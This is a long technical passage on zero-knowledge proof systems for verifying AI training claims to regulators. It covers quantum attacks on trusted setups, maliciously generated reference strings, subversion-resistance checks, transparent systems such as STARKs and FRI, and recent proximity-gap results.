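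Babbush and colleagues estimate that an attacker with 20 fast quantum computers would need more than nine months to get the keys of two thirds of Ethereum's validators. But a single computation on Ethereum's KZG string would let the attacker forge proofs that the network's data is available when it isn't. A single computation would also let an attacker forge proofs in Zcash's Sapling pool, which uses Groth16. The attacker would not need the proving key, because Groth16's verification key contains [α] and [δ], and recovering either α or δ is enough to forge.

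Solving the problem requires logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, each made of many physical qubits. It also requires Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time. Babbush and colleagues estimate that solving it for a 256-bit curve takes at most 90 million Toffoli gates with 1,200 logical qubits, or at most 70 million with 1,450. On superconducting hardware, they expect this to require fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and take 18 to 23 minutes.

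Google withheld the circuits so that attackers couldn't use them. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof that it has a circuit of the stated size that adds curve points correctly on 9,000 test inputs. The team made the proof with SP1 and Groth16, so anyone who relies on it also relies on a trusted setup that the full attack could break.

These figures are for secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures. It doesn't support pairings, so no KZG string uses it. Babbush and colleagues made no rigorous estimate for pairing curves, but they expect that breaking BN254 would take only moderately more resources. They expect BLS12-381, whose coordinates take 381 bits instead of 256, to need a somewhat larger machine, but one that the first capable computers could still match.

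*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published in June, describes comparable circuits in full. It includes a version for any prime, which gives a better idea of the resources needed to attack BN254, because the prime behind secp256k1 is very close to a power of two, which makes remainders easy to compute, and BN254's prime is not. With about 1,460 logical qubits, the full attack takes about 58 million Toffoli gates on secp256k1 and 84 million for a general 256-bit prime. The difference of roughly 46% supports Google's guess for BN254.

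### Estimates since March 2026

The estimates have kept falling. In *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), an open competition with AI-assisted research, more than 100 people worked on point addition, the operation that dominates the attack. In about two months they cut its product of qubits and gates by 86%, to less than half of Google's figure, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). The organizers cautioned that Google had counted resources differently. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used as its baseline a complete attack with about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million gates. Eight months earlier, Google's estimate was 70 million gates for the same number of qubits.

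Some new estimates are better in some respects and worse in others. The algorithm in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needs 1,333 logical qubits for a general 256-bit prime. But by the paper's formula, just one of the algorithm's many divisions takes about 107 million Toffoli gates, more than Google's whole attack.

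Most of this work concerns attackers who have little time. Someone who wants τ has no such deadline, because the string stays public and the secret keeps its value. Smaller and slower machines therefore threaten setups even if they can't intercept a payment. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) proposes one such machine, built from individually trapped atoms. Crypto Valley Journal's *Google Quantum AI sharply lowers the barrier to attacking Bitcoin’s cryptography* reports that about 26,000 of these qubits would break a 256-bit curve in roughly ten days. It also reports that all nine of the paper's authors own shares in Oratomic, a company developing such hardware. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives an estimate of 29,588 physical qubits and about 62 minutes, assuming a special qubit design almost eliminates one of the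 two main types of error.

Guang and colleagues split the attack into 102 separate runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, and combine the results on an ordinary computer. The quantum computer can start afresh after each run, so it has to stay free of errors for a much shorter time. In exchange, the total work is about nine times that of the three full-length runs the baseline attack needs to be almost sure of success. At the speed that Google assumes, all 102 runs would take about five hours. That is far too slow for attacking a Bitcoin payment, but a thief who wants the secret behind a reference string could easily wait.

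No existing quantum computer can run these attacks. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) put mid-2026 hardware at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits for the devices it compared, and at most about 100 logical qubits. Existing machines also can't compute for long enough. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a thread on a forum run by the US standards agency NIST, Marin Ivezic replied to Simon (2026) with an estimate that the longest error-corrected computation so far had about 10,000 operations. Even the shortened runs of the attack need more than a thousand times as many.

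The number of qubits may be a poor guide to when this changes. Babbush and colleagues argue that progress comes in jumps, as engineers solve one scaling problem after another, and that the leading groups may stop publishing as they get close. They think the first sign of a capable machine could be a theft on a blockchain. An attack on a setup might leave no such sign, because the attacker would do the computation in private and the forged proofs would look normal.

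Updating the string helps little here, because it would stop people who had bought the old secret but the owner of the quantum computer could recover the new one. Larger curves would only delay the attack. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking a 1,024-bit curve would take almost 5,000 logical qubits and about 64 times as long as breaking a 256-bit curve, and they expect machines that can break 1,024 bits to follow soon after the first that can break 256. The lasting remedy is to replace the commitment scheme. The Block reports that Ethereum aims to do this for its data layer, along with the rest of the network, by December 2029.

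## Parameters chosen by a dishonest party and the prover's privacy

A forger who steals setup secrets uses a correctly formed reference string. Whoever generates the string can also malform it, which can make honest proofs leak the prover's private data. If a regulator generates the string for a training circuit, it gains nothing by forging proofs to itself, but it might want to see the developer's data. If the developer generates the string instead, the regulator is at risk, because the developer can forge proofs of false claims.

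Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016) worked out how much security survives in each case in *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*. They had in mind the precedent of Dual EC, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency designed and that relied on two published curve points, P and Q. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that anyone who knew the number s with P = sQ could predict its output. The agency replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that Dual EC was part of a systematic effort to weaken standards, and in 2014 researchers demonstrated how to use the backdoor against TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

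### Security under a hostile string

Subversion soundness extends ordinary soundness, which assumes an honestly made string, to attackers who make the string themselves. If a proof system has this property, no efficient attacker can produce a string, a false statement and a proof that the verifier accepts under that string. A regulator could then safely use a string that the developer supplied.

Subversion zero knowledge protects the prover. For every efficient program that makes a string, there must be a simulator that, without using a witness, imitates everything the program sees, including the string, the program's random choices and the proofs it later receives. The ordinary definition of zero knowledge is easier to meet because the simulator makes the string and so knows its secrets.

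Bellare and colleagues also define a weaker kind of privacy, subversion witness indistinguishability. If two witnesses fit the same statement, the string's maker can't tell which one the prover used. A developer whose commitments fit two datasets would not reveal which one it trained on. The guarantee provides no privacy when only one witness exists.

Each property is easy to get alone. A prover could send the witness as its proof, which gives subversion soundness but no privacy. The prover could instead send an empty message to a verifier that accepts everything, which gives perfect privacy but no soundness.

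### Why zero knowledge rules out subversion soundness

Suppose a proof system has both ordinary zero knowledge and subversion soundness. For any claim, we can run the simulator to get a string and a proof, and give both to the verifier's program.

1. If the claim is true, the program accepts. It accepts honest proofs because of completeness, and a rejection would distinguish the simulated proof from an honest one, which zero knowledge rules out.
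2. If the claim is false, the program rejects. The simulator is an efficient program that anyone can run, so a cheater could use its string and its proof. Subversion soundness means that this cheater fails.
3. The program's answer therefore reveals whether the claim is true, and nobody needed the developer.

A proof system can combine subversion soundness with ordinary zero knowledge only for claims that a computer could decide quickly by itself. For any harder claim, the simulator must be able to get false statements accepted under a string it made, and a developer who makes the string can do the same. Subversion soundness rules this out because it also covers strings made by the simulator, so the older argument against zero-knowledge proofs without parameters applies here too. This limit holds even if the system protects privacy only under honestly made strings, because the argument needs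 only ordinary zero knowledge.

Claims about training need knowledge soundness, which has the same problem. A cheater could present random bytes as commitments to a dataset and weights, then run the simulator. The verifier's program would accept unless it could tell random bytes from real hashes. If knowledge soundness held under the cheater's string, an efficient algorithm could extract a dataset that hashes to those bytes, which nobody knows how to find. Fuchsbauer, in *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* (2018), knew of no system that combines knowledge soundness under a dishonestly chosen string with even witness indistinguishability.

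Bellare and colleagues showed which combinations are still possible.

| Combination | Possible? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge with subversion soundness | Only for claims that anyone can decide | The argument above |
| Ordinary soundness with subversion zero knowledge | Yes | A strong assumption about what the string's maker must know |
| Subversion soundness with subversion witness indistinguishability | Yes | A standard assumption; the proofs use no string, so nobody can tamper with one |
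| Ordinary soundness and zero knowledge, with witness indistinguishability under a hostile string | Yes | Only that some sound zero-knowledge system exists |

A developer with trade secrets would want subversion zero knowledge, and so would have to give up subversion soundness.

### How a malformed string leaks

Groth16 hides the private values by adding r·δ to A and s·δ to B. Suppose the regulator makes the string for the one-weight model with δ = 0 and τ = 2, the number assigned to the second constraint. Both added terms are then zero, so A = α + U(2) = 4. The regulator chose α = 3, so it learns that U(2) = 1. U(2) is the left factor of the second constraint, p − y, and y = 5, so the private value p is 6.

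In a real circuit, the regulator could choose a constraint whose left factor is a single weight and recover that weight from the proof. The proof contains it only as a curve point, but a weight stored in 16 bits has 65,536 possible values, so the regulator can try them all.

A developer that tests its own proofs would notice that most proofs under such a string fail. But testing can also leak information. The regulator could rig the verification key so that the public side of the equation adds up to 12. Since B = 4 + 2 = 6 and α·β = 12, the test becomes 4 · 6 = 12 + 12, which holds for p = 6 and fails for p = 7. The regulator then learns whether its guess was right by seeing whether the developer sends the proof.

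### The Sudoku buyer

Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues, in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (2017), demonstrated a leak of this kind in working software. The Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell had proposed a way to sell information for bitcoin in 2011, and in 2016 he and Sean Bowe implemented it for Sudoku solutions. The seller sends the buyer an encrypted solution, a hash of the key, and a proof that the key decrypts it to a correct solution. The buyer then posts a payment that the seller can collect only by publishing the key. The buyer made the reference string, since only the buyer had to be convinced, and the seller's software didn't check it.

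The software used the same older proof system as Zcash's first release. Its circuit represented each Sudoku cell by nine private values, one for each digit: 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. A buyer could test a guess about a cell by learning just one of these values.

Campanelli and colleagues considered three attacks, of which only the third works. Replacing the circuit with one that outputs the secret fails because the seller's software works out the polynomials itself. Setting τ to the number of a constraint produces a leaking proof, but the software tests each proof before sending it, and the leaking proof fails the test. In the third attack, the buyer replaces nearly all the points in the proving key with zero, keeping those that belong to the chosen private value. One part of the proof is then zero if the value is 0, and a point the buyer recognizes if it is 1. The zeros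 also make the verification equations balance, so the proof passes the test and the software sends it.

Campanelli and colleagues ran this attack against the unmodified seller software. With one guess, the buyer had at least a 1/9 chance of learning the exact digit in a cell without paying. Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017) stresses that Maxwell's original idea remains sound and that the flaw lies in trusting the buyer with the setup.

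### The checks a prover can run

Fuchsbauer showed that Groth16 has subversion zero knowledge if the prover first checks the string and refuses to use a bad one. The checks use pairings and public points and need no secrets. The table lists the numbers hidden in the points of the honest example, but the prover sees only the points.

| What the prover checks | One-weight example |
|---|---|
| The fixed points G and H are not zero | 1 and 1 |
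| α, β, γ, δ and t(τ) are not zero | 3, 4, 1, 7 and 12 |
| The powers of τ come from the same number in both groups | 1 and 5 in each |
| β and δ are the same in both groups | 4 and 4; 7 and 7 |
| The points for private values match the circuit | 74 · 7 = 13 = K₅ |
| The points for the quotient match the circuit | 45 · 7 = 12 = t(5) |
| The verification key uses the same α, β and δ, and its points for public values match the circuit | Hidden values 0, 0, −16, −5 and −4, with γ = 1 |

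The regulator's rigged string fails the second check twice, because both δ and t(2) are zero.

If a string passes every check, the honest setup procedure would produce the same string from some set of secrets, though its maker may have chosen those secrets deliberately. Since δ is not zero, the blinding works as usual, and the proofs have the same distribution for every valid witness. This part of the argument needs no unproven assumption, so even a regulator with unlimited computing power couldn't tell from the proofs which of several matching datasets the developer had used.

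Full zero knowledge also needs a simulator, which must get the secrets from the string's maker. Fuchsbauer assumes that anyone who produces points hiding c, c·s and c·s², together with a matching pair in the second group, must know s, meaning that an efficient algorithm can compute s from the maker's program and its random choices. The proof uses this assumption, called square knowledge of exponent, twice.

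First, a real string contains points for 1, τ and τ², so its maker must know τ. The simulator can then compute t(τ) and divide the point for t(τ)/δ by it to get a point for 1/δ. Each of the numbers 1/δ, 1 and δ (29, 1 and 7 in the example) is δ times the one before, just as each of 1, τ and τ² is τ times the one before, so the maker must also know δ.

With τ and δ, the simulator can add offsets to the published points for α and β, as the thief who knew only δ did to get the proof 20, 30, 15. It never learns α, and it couldn't, because a string's maker can pick a random point for α without knowing the number. Whoever makes a valid string could therefore have produced the same kind of proof without the developer, so they learn nothing new from the developer's proof.

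Fuchsbauer proved the assumption for attackers who can't exploit any special feature of the curve, even if they can create points by hashing, but nobody has proved it for actual curves. The definition also doesn't cover attackers who have outside information. For example, a regulator could copy the powers of τ from Ethereum's ceremony without knowing τ. If that ceremony was honest, ordinary zero knowledge covers this case, and the guarantee about different witnesses holds even if it wasn't.

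Abdolmaleki and colleagues independently proposed a protected version of Groth16 in 2017 and published a fuller account as *On Subversion-Resistant SNARKs* (2020). According to Fuchsbauer, their version adds two points to the string for each multiplication constraint and relies on a stronger assumption. In Fuchsbauer's version, the string already contains everything the checks need. Some assumption about the maker's knowledge is hard to avoid, because *On QA-NIZK in the BPK Model* (Abdolmaleki, Lipmaa and colleagues, 2018) showed that a simulator for subversion zero knowledge has to use the inner workings of the maker's program.

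### What the checks cost

For the Sudoku software, Campanelli and colleagues estimated that full checks would take more than an hour, compared with 5.5 seconds to make the proof. They counted seven pairing tests for each of about 115,000 constraints, at 4.5 milliseconds per test. At that rate, a billion constraints would take about a year.

This estimate is too pessimistic for training. A prover can multiply each equation by its own random number, add them all up and test only the sum, which will almost always fail if any equation is false. The check then takes a few pairings, plus other work comparable to making one proof. Fuchsbauer also notes that each string needs checking only once, so a developer can use the same checked string for many training runs. The Sudoku seller would have to repeat the check for every buyer who brought a new string.

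Campanelli and colleagues preferred a faster fix, in which the seller makes only a few quick tests meant to ensure witness indistinguishability. This property hides which of several valid witnesses the seller used, but a Sudoku puzzle normally has only one solution, so they also changed the protocol. The seller sends a value y, computed with one hash function if the solution is correct and with another if it is wrong, and the buyer should not be able to tell which before paying. *WI is Not Enough* (Fuchsbauer, 2019) showed that the efficient fixes are flawed. Witness indistinguishability applies to two witnesses for the same statement, but a correct and a wrong solution normally lead to different values of y, and so to different statements.

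### Who can make the string

Checking the string protects the developer's weights and data even if everyone involved in the setup was dishonest. Fuchsbauer argues informally that Zcash payments would likewise have stayed private for users who checked the parameters, even if all six participants in its first ceremony had colluded.

The regulator has no comparable test for whether contributors deleted their secrets, so it still has to trust that at least one of them did. Fuchsbauer's privacy proof even relies on the string's maker having known τ.

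The regulator could avoid this by making the string alone. The developer would run the checks, and the regulator would know whether it had kept its own secrets safe. But the proofs would convince others, such as a foreign government or a customer, only if they trusted the regulator not to forge them.

Campanelli and colleagues suggested that the buyer and the seller generate the string together. For training, the regulator and the developer could each contribute to both phases of a Groth16 setup. The regulator would rely on having deleted its own secrets, and the developer would rely on the checks, so neither would have to trust the other. Outsiders would still have to trust that the two hadn't colluded.

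## Proof systems that need no trusted setup

Transparent proof systems do not require outsiders to trust the people behind a setup. Some use curve points that anyone can derive from a public phrase, and others use only a hash function. Their proofs are longer than Groth16's, and the systems rely on their own assumptions.

### Points derived from a phrase

The systems built on curve points start from the Pedersen commitment, which needs two public points, G and J. To commit to a number m, the owner picks a random r and publishes

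C = m·G + r·J

Suppose J hides 20, again modulo 101, though nobody knows this. A commitment to 3 with r = 2 then hides 3 + 2·20 = 43. To open it, the owner reveals 3 and 2, and anyone can use them to recompute the commitment.

*Doubly-efficient zkSNARKs without trusted setup*, by Wahby, Tzialla and colleagues, distinguishes the two guarantees that a commitment of this kind gives. Hiding is perfect because, for every m, exactly one r produces the same point, so the point reveals nothing about m even to someone with unlimited computing power. Binding is only computational, because it fails if anyone learns that J = 20·G. That person could open the commitment above as 7 with r = 22, since 7 + 22·20 = 447, which is 43 modulo 101.

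To make J, a designer hashes a phrase such as "second generator, attempt 1" and treats the result as the first coordinate of a curve point. About half of all values are the first coordinate of some point on the curve. If this one isn't, the designer hashes the phrase again with "attempt 2", and so on.

A cheater could try to learn the relation in two ways. The cheater could start with the number 20 and easily compute J, but would then need a phrase that hashes to that exact point, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses to find. Or the cheater could start with a phrase and hash it to a point, but would then have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find the number relating that point to G. Trying thousands of phrases doesn't help, because each one gives another random point with an unknown relation to G. The US National Security Agency gave no derivation of this kind for the two points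 in Dual EC, so outsiders couldn't rule out that it had chosen the number relating them first.

Committing to a polynomial takes one point for each coefficient, each hashed from its own phrase. If G₀ hides 1 and G₁ hides 20, the commitment to 3 + X hides 3·1 + 1·20 = 23. A KZG commitment uses the same sum with τ in place of 20. KZG's points hide successive powers of τ, and this pattern lets the verifier check an opening with one pairing equation. Hashed points have no such pattern, so the owner has to prove the opening another way.

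### Bulletproofs, Hyrax and Halo

Bulletproofs, which Benedikt Bünz and colleagues published in 2018, shrink the problem by half in each round. Take the commitment 23 to the coefficients 3 and 1. The owner multiplies each coefficient by the other one's point and sends the results, 3·20 = 60 and 1·1 = 1. The verifier replies with a random number, say 2. The two coefficients then fold into 3 + 2·1 = 5, and the two points fold into 2·1 + 20 = 22. The owner reveals the 5, and the verifier checks

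5 · 22 = 2·23 + 60 + 2²·1

Both sides equal 110. The polynomial's claimed value at a chosen point folds by the same rule. With a billion coefficients, there are 30 rounds of two points each, so the proof is about 2 kilobytes. But the verifier has to calculate the last folded point from all the original ones, which takes about a billion curve operations.

Hyrax, by Wahby and colleagues, reduces the verifier's work by arranging the coefficients in a square and committing to each row separately. A billion coefficients make about 32,000 rows. Because Pedersen commitments can be added, the verifier can combine the row commitments using public weights, and the owner opens one combined row. Proof size and the verifier's work on the commitment grow with the square root of the number of private values.

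The rest of Hyrax checks the circuit layer by layer, so the prover needs curve operations only for the private values and its own messages, not for every gate. In tests on modest problems against five competitors, only the slowest competitor had smaller proofs, and Hyrax's prover and verifier were each faster than three of the five. Verification takes the least work when the circuit consists of many identical copies. Training has this structure if the private values include the weights after every step, since each step can then be checked separately. But a model with a billion weights and a thousand training steps would then have a trillion private values, and the row commitments alone would take about 32 megabytes.

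Halo, which Sean Bowe, Jack Grigg and Daira Hopwood introduced in 2019, instead postpones the verifier's long calculation in Bulletproofs. In the example, the folded point 22 is itself a commitment to the polynomial 2 + X, and the verifier already knows the 2. In general, the last point is a commitment to a polynomial that the verifier can evaluate in a few steps. So the prover can state the last point, and the next proof in a chain can merge that claim with its own. Whoever checks the end of the chain then does the long calculation once for the whole chain. Zcash's Orchard pool uses a successor, Halo 2.

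The terms used to describe a proof system can mislead readers about whether it needs a trusted setup. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes proofs that an answer came from DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. The paper says that no trusted setup is necessary, but it also mentions "universal and updatable structured reference strings", a phrase that normally refers to KZG, which does need one. The paper's proof software, Kimchi, can't use KZG because it runs on curves without a usable pairing, and its public parameters are curve points generated by hashing. A regulator who sees the phrase should ask how the points were generated.

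### What one quantum computation would break

A quantum computer that could recover τ from a KZG string could also find the number that links two hashed points. Suppose its owner learns that G₁ = 20·G₀. Adding 16 to the coefficient of X and subtracting 16·20 = 320 from the constant then leaves the commitment unchanged. Modulo 101, this turns 3 + X, which has the commitment 23, into 87 + 17X, which has the commitment 87 + 17·20 = 427 = 23. At 2, 3 + X equals 5, but 87 + 17X equals 121 = 20, the same false value that a forger who knew τ obtained from the KZG commitment.

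A forger needs only one relation, even if the system uses a billion points. By replacing 16 with a different number, the forger can reach any value at any X except 20, and a random challenge has a negligible chance of being 20. Everyone who uses the system shares the same points, so a single computation permanently breaks binding for all of them. A developer that bought the relation could open a commitment from years earlier as a different dataset. Generating new points from a new phrase would help only until someone ran the computation again.

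Hiding would still hold, because it does not depend on limits to an attacker's computing power. Weights that a developer commits to today would stay secret, and a commitment that the developer opened before such machines existed would still be good evidence if a reliable record showed when it was opened.

### Committing with a Merkle tree

Hash-based systems avoid curves altogether. The prover evaluates a polynomial at many points and commits to the list of values. For 3 + X at the points 1, 10, 100 and 91, the values are 4, 13, 2 and 94. (The points are the powers of 10 modulo 101, and they form two pairs with opposite signs, since 100 = −1 and 91 = −10.)

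The prover hashes each of the four values, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into one. These hashes form a Merkle tree, and the prover publishes only the final hash, called the root, which is typically 32 bytes. To open the second value, the prover sends 13, the hash of 4 (the first value), and the joint hash of the last two values. The verifier recomputes the root and checks that it matches the published one. To change the 13 after publishing the root, the prover would need two different inputs with the same hash. With about a million values, an opening needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

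Silvio Micali combined Merkle trees with a few random queries to build what zkSecurity's *10 Must-Read Papers That Shaped Modern Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes as possibly the first SNARK. The underlying proofs were too large for practical use, and later systems made them manageable by adding interaction.

### Testing for low degree

A prover can put any numbers into a tree, so the root alone doesn't show that the values come from a low-degree polynomial. FRI, which Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues published in 2018, tests whether they do. In this example, the prover claims that the four values lie on a straight line.

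1. After the prover has published the root, the verifier sends a random number, say 5.
2. For each pair of opposite points x and −x, the prover adds two quantities: half the sum of the two values, and 5 times their difference divided by 2x. For the points 1 and −1, this gives 3 + 5·1 = 8. For 10 and −10, it also gives 8.
3. A straight line always folds into a constant, so the prover sends the 8. A longer polynomial folds into one with half as many coefficients, and the prover commits to the new values and repeats the procedure.
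4. The verifier picks random positions, asks the prover to open the values there, and checks that each round follows from the one before.

If the prover had committed to 50 instead of 94, the second pair would fold into 98 while the first still gave 8. The prover can send only one constant, so a query to a randomly chosen pair exposes the fraud half the time. Twenty independent queries would miss it about once in a million attempts.

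In 2018, Ben-Sasson, Iddo Bentov, Yinon Horesh and Michael Riabzev also presented the STARK, a proof system that turns a whole computation into tests of this kind. The idea resembles the quotient polynomial in Groth16. In the one-weight model, an honest prover's quotient h was 1 everywhere. For the false claim that the new weight is 0, the division gives (X − 3)/(X − 2), which isn't a polynomial. At the points 3, 4, 5 and 6 its values are 0, 51, 68 and 26, and no straight line passes through more than two of them. A prover that commits to these values fails the low-degree test, and one that commits to others fails when the verifier opens U, V and W at the same points and repeats the division.

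STARKs represent the computation as a table in which each row follows from the previous one by a fixed rule. This format suits training, which repeats one step many times.

### Comparison with Groth16 and KZG systems

Wahby and colleagues reported STARK proofs of hundreds of kilobytes that took tens of milliseconds to check. The table compares these with the other systems, with proof sizes for Bulletproofs and Hyrax calculated for a billion private values.

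| System | Public parameters | Proof size | Verification time | Assumptions | Quantum exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Structured string for each circuit | 128 bytes on BN254 | About 1 millisecond | Destroyed setup secrets; pairing curve | One computation allows forgery |
| PLONK with KZG | One structured string for many circuits | 480 bytes on BN254 | A few milliseconds | Destroyed τ; pairing curve; random oracle | One computation allows forgery |
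| Bulletproofs | Hashed points, as many as private values | About 2 kilobytes | Grows in line with the circuit | Discrete logarithms; random oracle | One computation breaks binding |
| Hyrax | Hashed points, about the square root of that number | About 1 megabyte, plus messages for each layer | Grows more slowly than a repetitive circuit | Discrete logarithms; random oracle | One computation breaks binding |
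| STARK with FRI | A choice of hash function | Hundreds of kilobytes | Tens of milliseconds | Hash function; random oracle; results on Reed–Solomon codes | No known attack beyond faster guessing |

Users of transparent systems trust mathematical claims that anyone can examine, whereas Groth16 and KZG users trust that a contributor deleted a secret. There is no ceremony whose participants could gain an advantage, and a regulator can check the parameters without knowing who made them. However, a flaw in a widely used hash function or a false claim about codes would affect every system that depends on it, while a leaked secret affects only one reference string. Designers can often respond by changing the parameters, for example by increasing the number of queries, but this doesn't help with proofs that verifiers have already accepted.

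### Replacing the verifier with a hash

The verifier chose the random numbers in these examples. In a one-message proof such as PLONK, the prover computes them by hashing everything in the proof up to that point. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed this method in 1986. Groth16 doesn't need it because its proof involves no random challenges.

The prover can now retry in private, changing its first message until the hash yields a challenge that lets a false proof pass. If one attempt in 2⁹⁶ succeeds, the prover needs about 2⁹⁶ hashes, which RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model* estimates would take a million high-end graphics cards about 100,000 years. Some systems also require more computation for each attempt. With 16 bits of "proof of work", for example, the prover must search for a number that gives the hash a rare form, which takes about 65,000 tries on average.

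Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir method use the random-oracle model, which replaces the hash function with an imaginary one that returns a fresh random number for each new input. A real hash function is a short public program, and a forger can put it inside another program. Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov exploited this difference in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) to attack a standard proof system of the layer-by-layer type that Hyrax also uses.

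A small example shows the trick. Suppose a circuit has two outputs and the prover claims that both are 0. The verifier doesn't compare them separately. It derives a challenge r by hashing the prover's first message, and tests one combination:

(1 − r)·(first output) + r·(second output) = 0

The attacker designs a circuit that computes r from the private data and outputs r and r − 1. If r is 7, the outputs are 7 and 6, and the combination is −6·7 + 7·6 = 0, which is the value the verifier checks for. The rest of the proof is computed correctly, so the verifier accepts a false claim about the outputs. Changing the hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can build a circuit around the new one.

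Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that any circuit has a counterpart that computes the same function but for which they could forge proofs. A regulator therefore can't rule out the attack by testing a training program's outputs, and has to inspect the program itself. The attack needs a circuit built for the purpose, so it mainly matters when the prover writes the circuit, as a developer might. Succinct, the company behind SP1, says it avoids the attack by keeping the depth of its circuit below that of the hash function.

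### How much each FRI query is worth

The values of a low-degree polynomial at many points form a Reed–Solomon codeword. The code's rate is the number of coefficients divided by the number of points, which is 2/4 in the example. FRI can only show that a committed list is close to a codeword, because the verifier never reads most of the list. If the list differs from every codeword in a fraction δ of its positions, one query fails to detect this with probability about 1 − δ.

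The analysis also requires that if a list is far from every codeword, its folded version is far too, for all but a tiny share of challenges. Researchers call this a proximity gap, and the largest δ for which it holds determines how many queries a system needs. LambdaClass' *A sharper look at FRI* gives the safest limit, within which at most one codeword can be near any list. The table shows the queries needed for 128 bits of security at rate 1/2, counting only the errors that queries are meant to catch.

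| Limit on δ | Value at rate 1/2 | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding: half of (1 − rate) | 0.25 | 309 |
| Johnson radius: 1 − √rate | 0.293 | 256 |
| Capacity: 1 − rate | 0.5 | 128 |

In 2020 Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved that the gap holds up to the Johnson radius and conjectured that it holds almost up to capacity. Many deployed systems rely on the conjecture because it roughly halves the number of queries. SP1 Turbo, the older version of Succinct's system, uses 100 queries at rate 1/2 and counts each as one bit of security. At the Johnson radius, the same 100 queries would provide only 50 bits of security, plus 16 from proof of work.

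*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, November 2025) disproved the conjectures that extend to capacity, including those behind FRI and two of its successors. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* counted six related papers in quick succession and noted that many commentators called them a huge blow. The counterexamples lie very close to capacity. The simple one in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) works only at a distance from capacity that shrinks as the code gets longer. Succinct maintains that SP1 Turbo's parameters still conjecturally give 100 bits of security.

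The Ethereum Foundation set up the Proximity Prize to settle the remaining questions, which Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) surveyed in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*. In *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (August 2026), the Foundation acknowledged that deployed systems fully reach the 128-bit security they aim for only if the conjectures hold. It also announced an open contest in which people use AI agents to raise the proven security of one specific code, and a proof checker tests every submission.

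An early contest entry passed the Johnson radius for a code of length 262,144 by only ten positions. Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues built on its idea in *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (2026). With help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, they proved in September that, over prime fields, the number of codewords near any list stays manageable at every fixed distance below capacity. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) extended the result to a strong form of the proximity gap. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) gave a simpler account that also covers larger fields built from a prime, if the prime exceeds the number of coefficients.

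These theorems don't yet justify the parameters of deployed systems. For a code of length n over a field with q elements, Jeronimo bounds the share of unlucky challenges by nᶜ/q, where c depends on the distance from capacity. If n is 2²⁰ and q is 2¹²⁴, a common field size, c must be below 1.2 to keep this bound below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Jeronimo explicitly makes no claim to practical constants. Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami (2026) point out in *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* that the exponent in the bound by Brakensiek and colleagues grows doubly exponentially as the distance from capacity shrinks.

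Alrabiah and colleagues also found that over fields whose arithmetic is built on a small prime such as 2, some codes have enormous numbers of nearby codewords just past the Johnson radius. With the prime 2, this happens at rate 1/4, so designers of proof systems over binary fields can't assume the general conjecture beyond that radius. For prime fields, Alrabiah and colleagues showed that the number of nearby codewords doesn't always stay below a constant. At a rate of about 1/3 and a distance of about 1/2, some lists have at least n codewords. This reduces security much less than the binary case does. If n is a million, allowing for that many codewords lowers a typical security estimate by roughly 20 bits.

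As of December 2026, designers who want a proven guarantee at practical sizes still have to stay at or near the Johnson radius and accept more queries. SP1 Hypercube, the newer version of Succinct's system, uses only proven results and stays in the unique-decoding range. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that the Ethereum Foundation wants the proof systems it supports to reach 128 bits of provable security by the end of 2026, with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes. Its interim goal is 100 bits.

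### Wrappers bring the setup back

Posting a few hundred kilobytes to a blockchain is expensive, so many projects follow RISC Zero's approach and wrap their STARKs in a short proof. That proof usually uses Groth16 or PLONK with KZG, both of which need a trusted setup.

RISC Zero publishes the assumptions behind each stage of its system.

| Stage | Assumptions | Bits of security | Quantum-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
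| RISC-V prover, which proves that a program ran | Random-oracle model; Toy Problem Conjecture | 96 | Yes |
| Recursion prover, which combines those proofs | Random-oracle model; Toy Problem Conjecture | 99 | Yes |
| STARK-to-SNARK prover, which makes the wrapper | Security of the BN254 curve; a knowledge-of-exponent assumption; integrity of the Groth16 ceremony | 99+ | No |

The Toy Problem Conjecture states that the best known attack on STARKs is the best possible one. It is one of the optimistic claims that researchers have been testing since 2025. An attacker needs to break only one of the assumptions in the table. Someone who knows the wrapper's δ can skip the first two stages, because the contract that checks the wrapper never receives the proofs from those stages.

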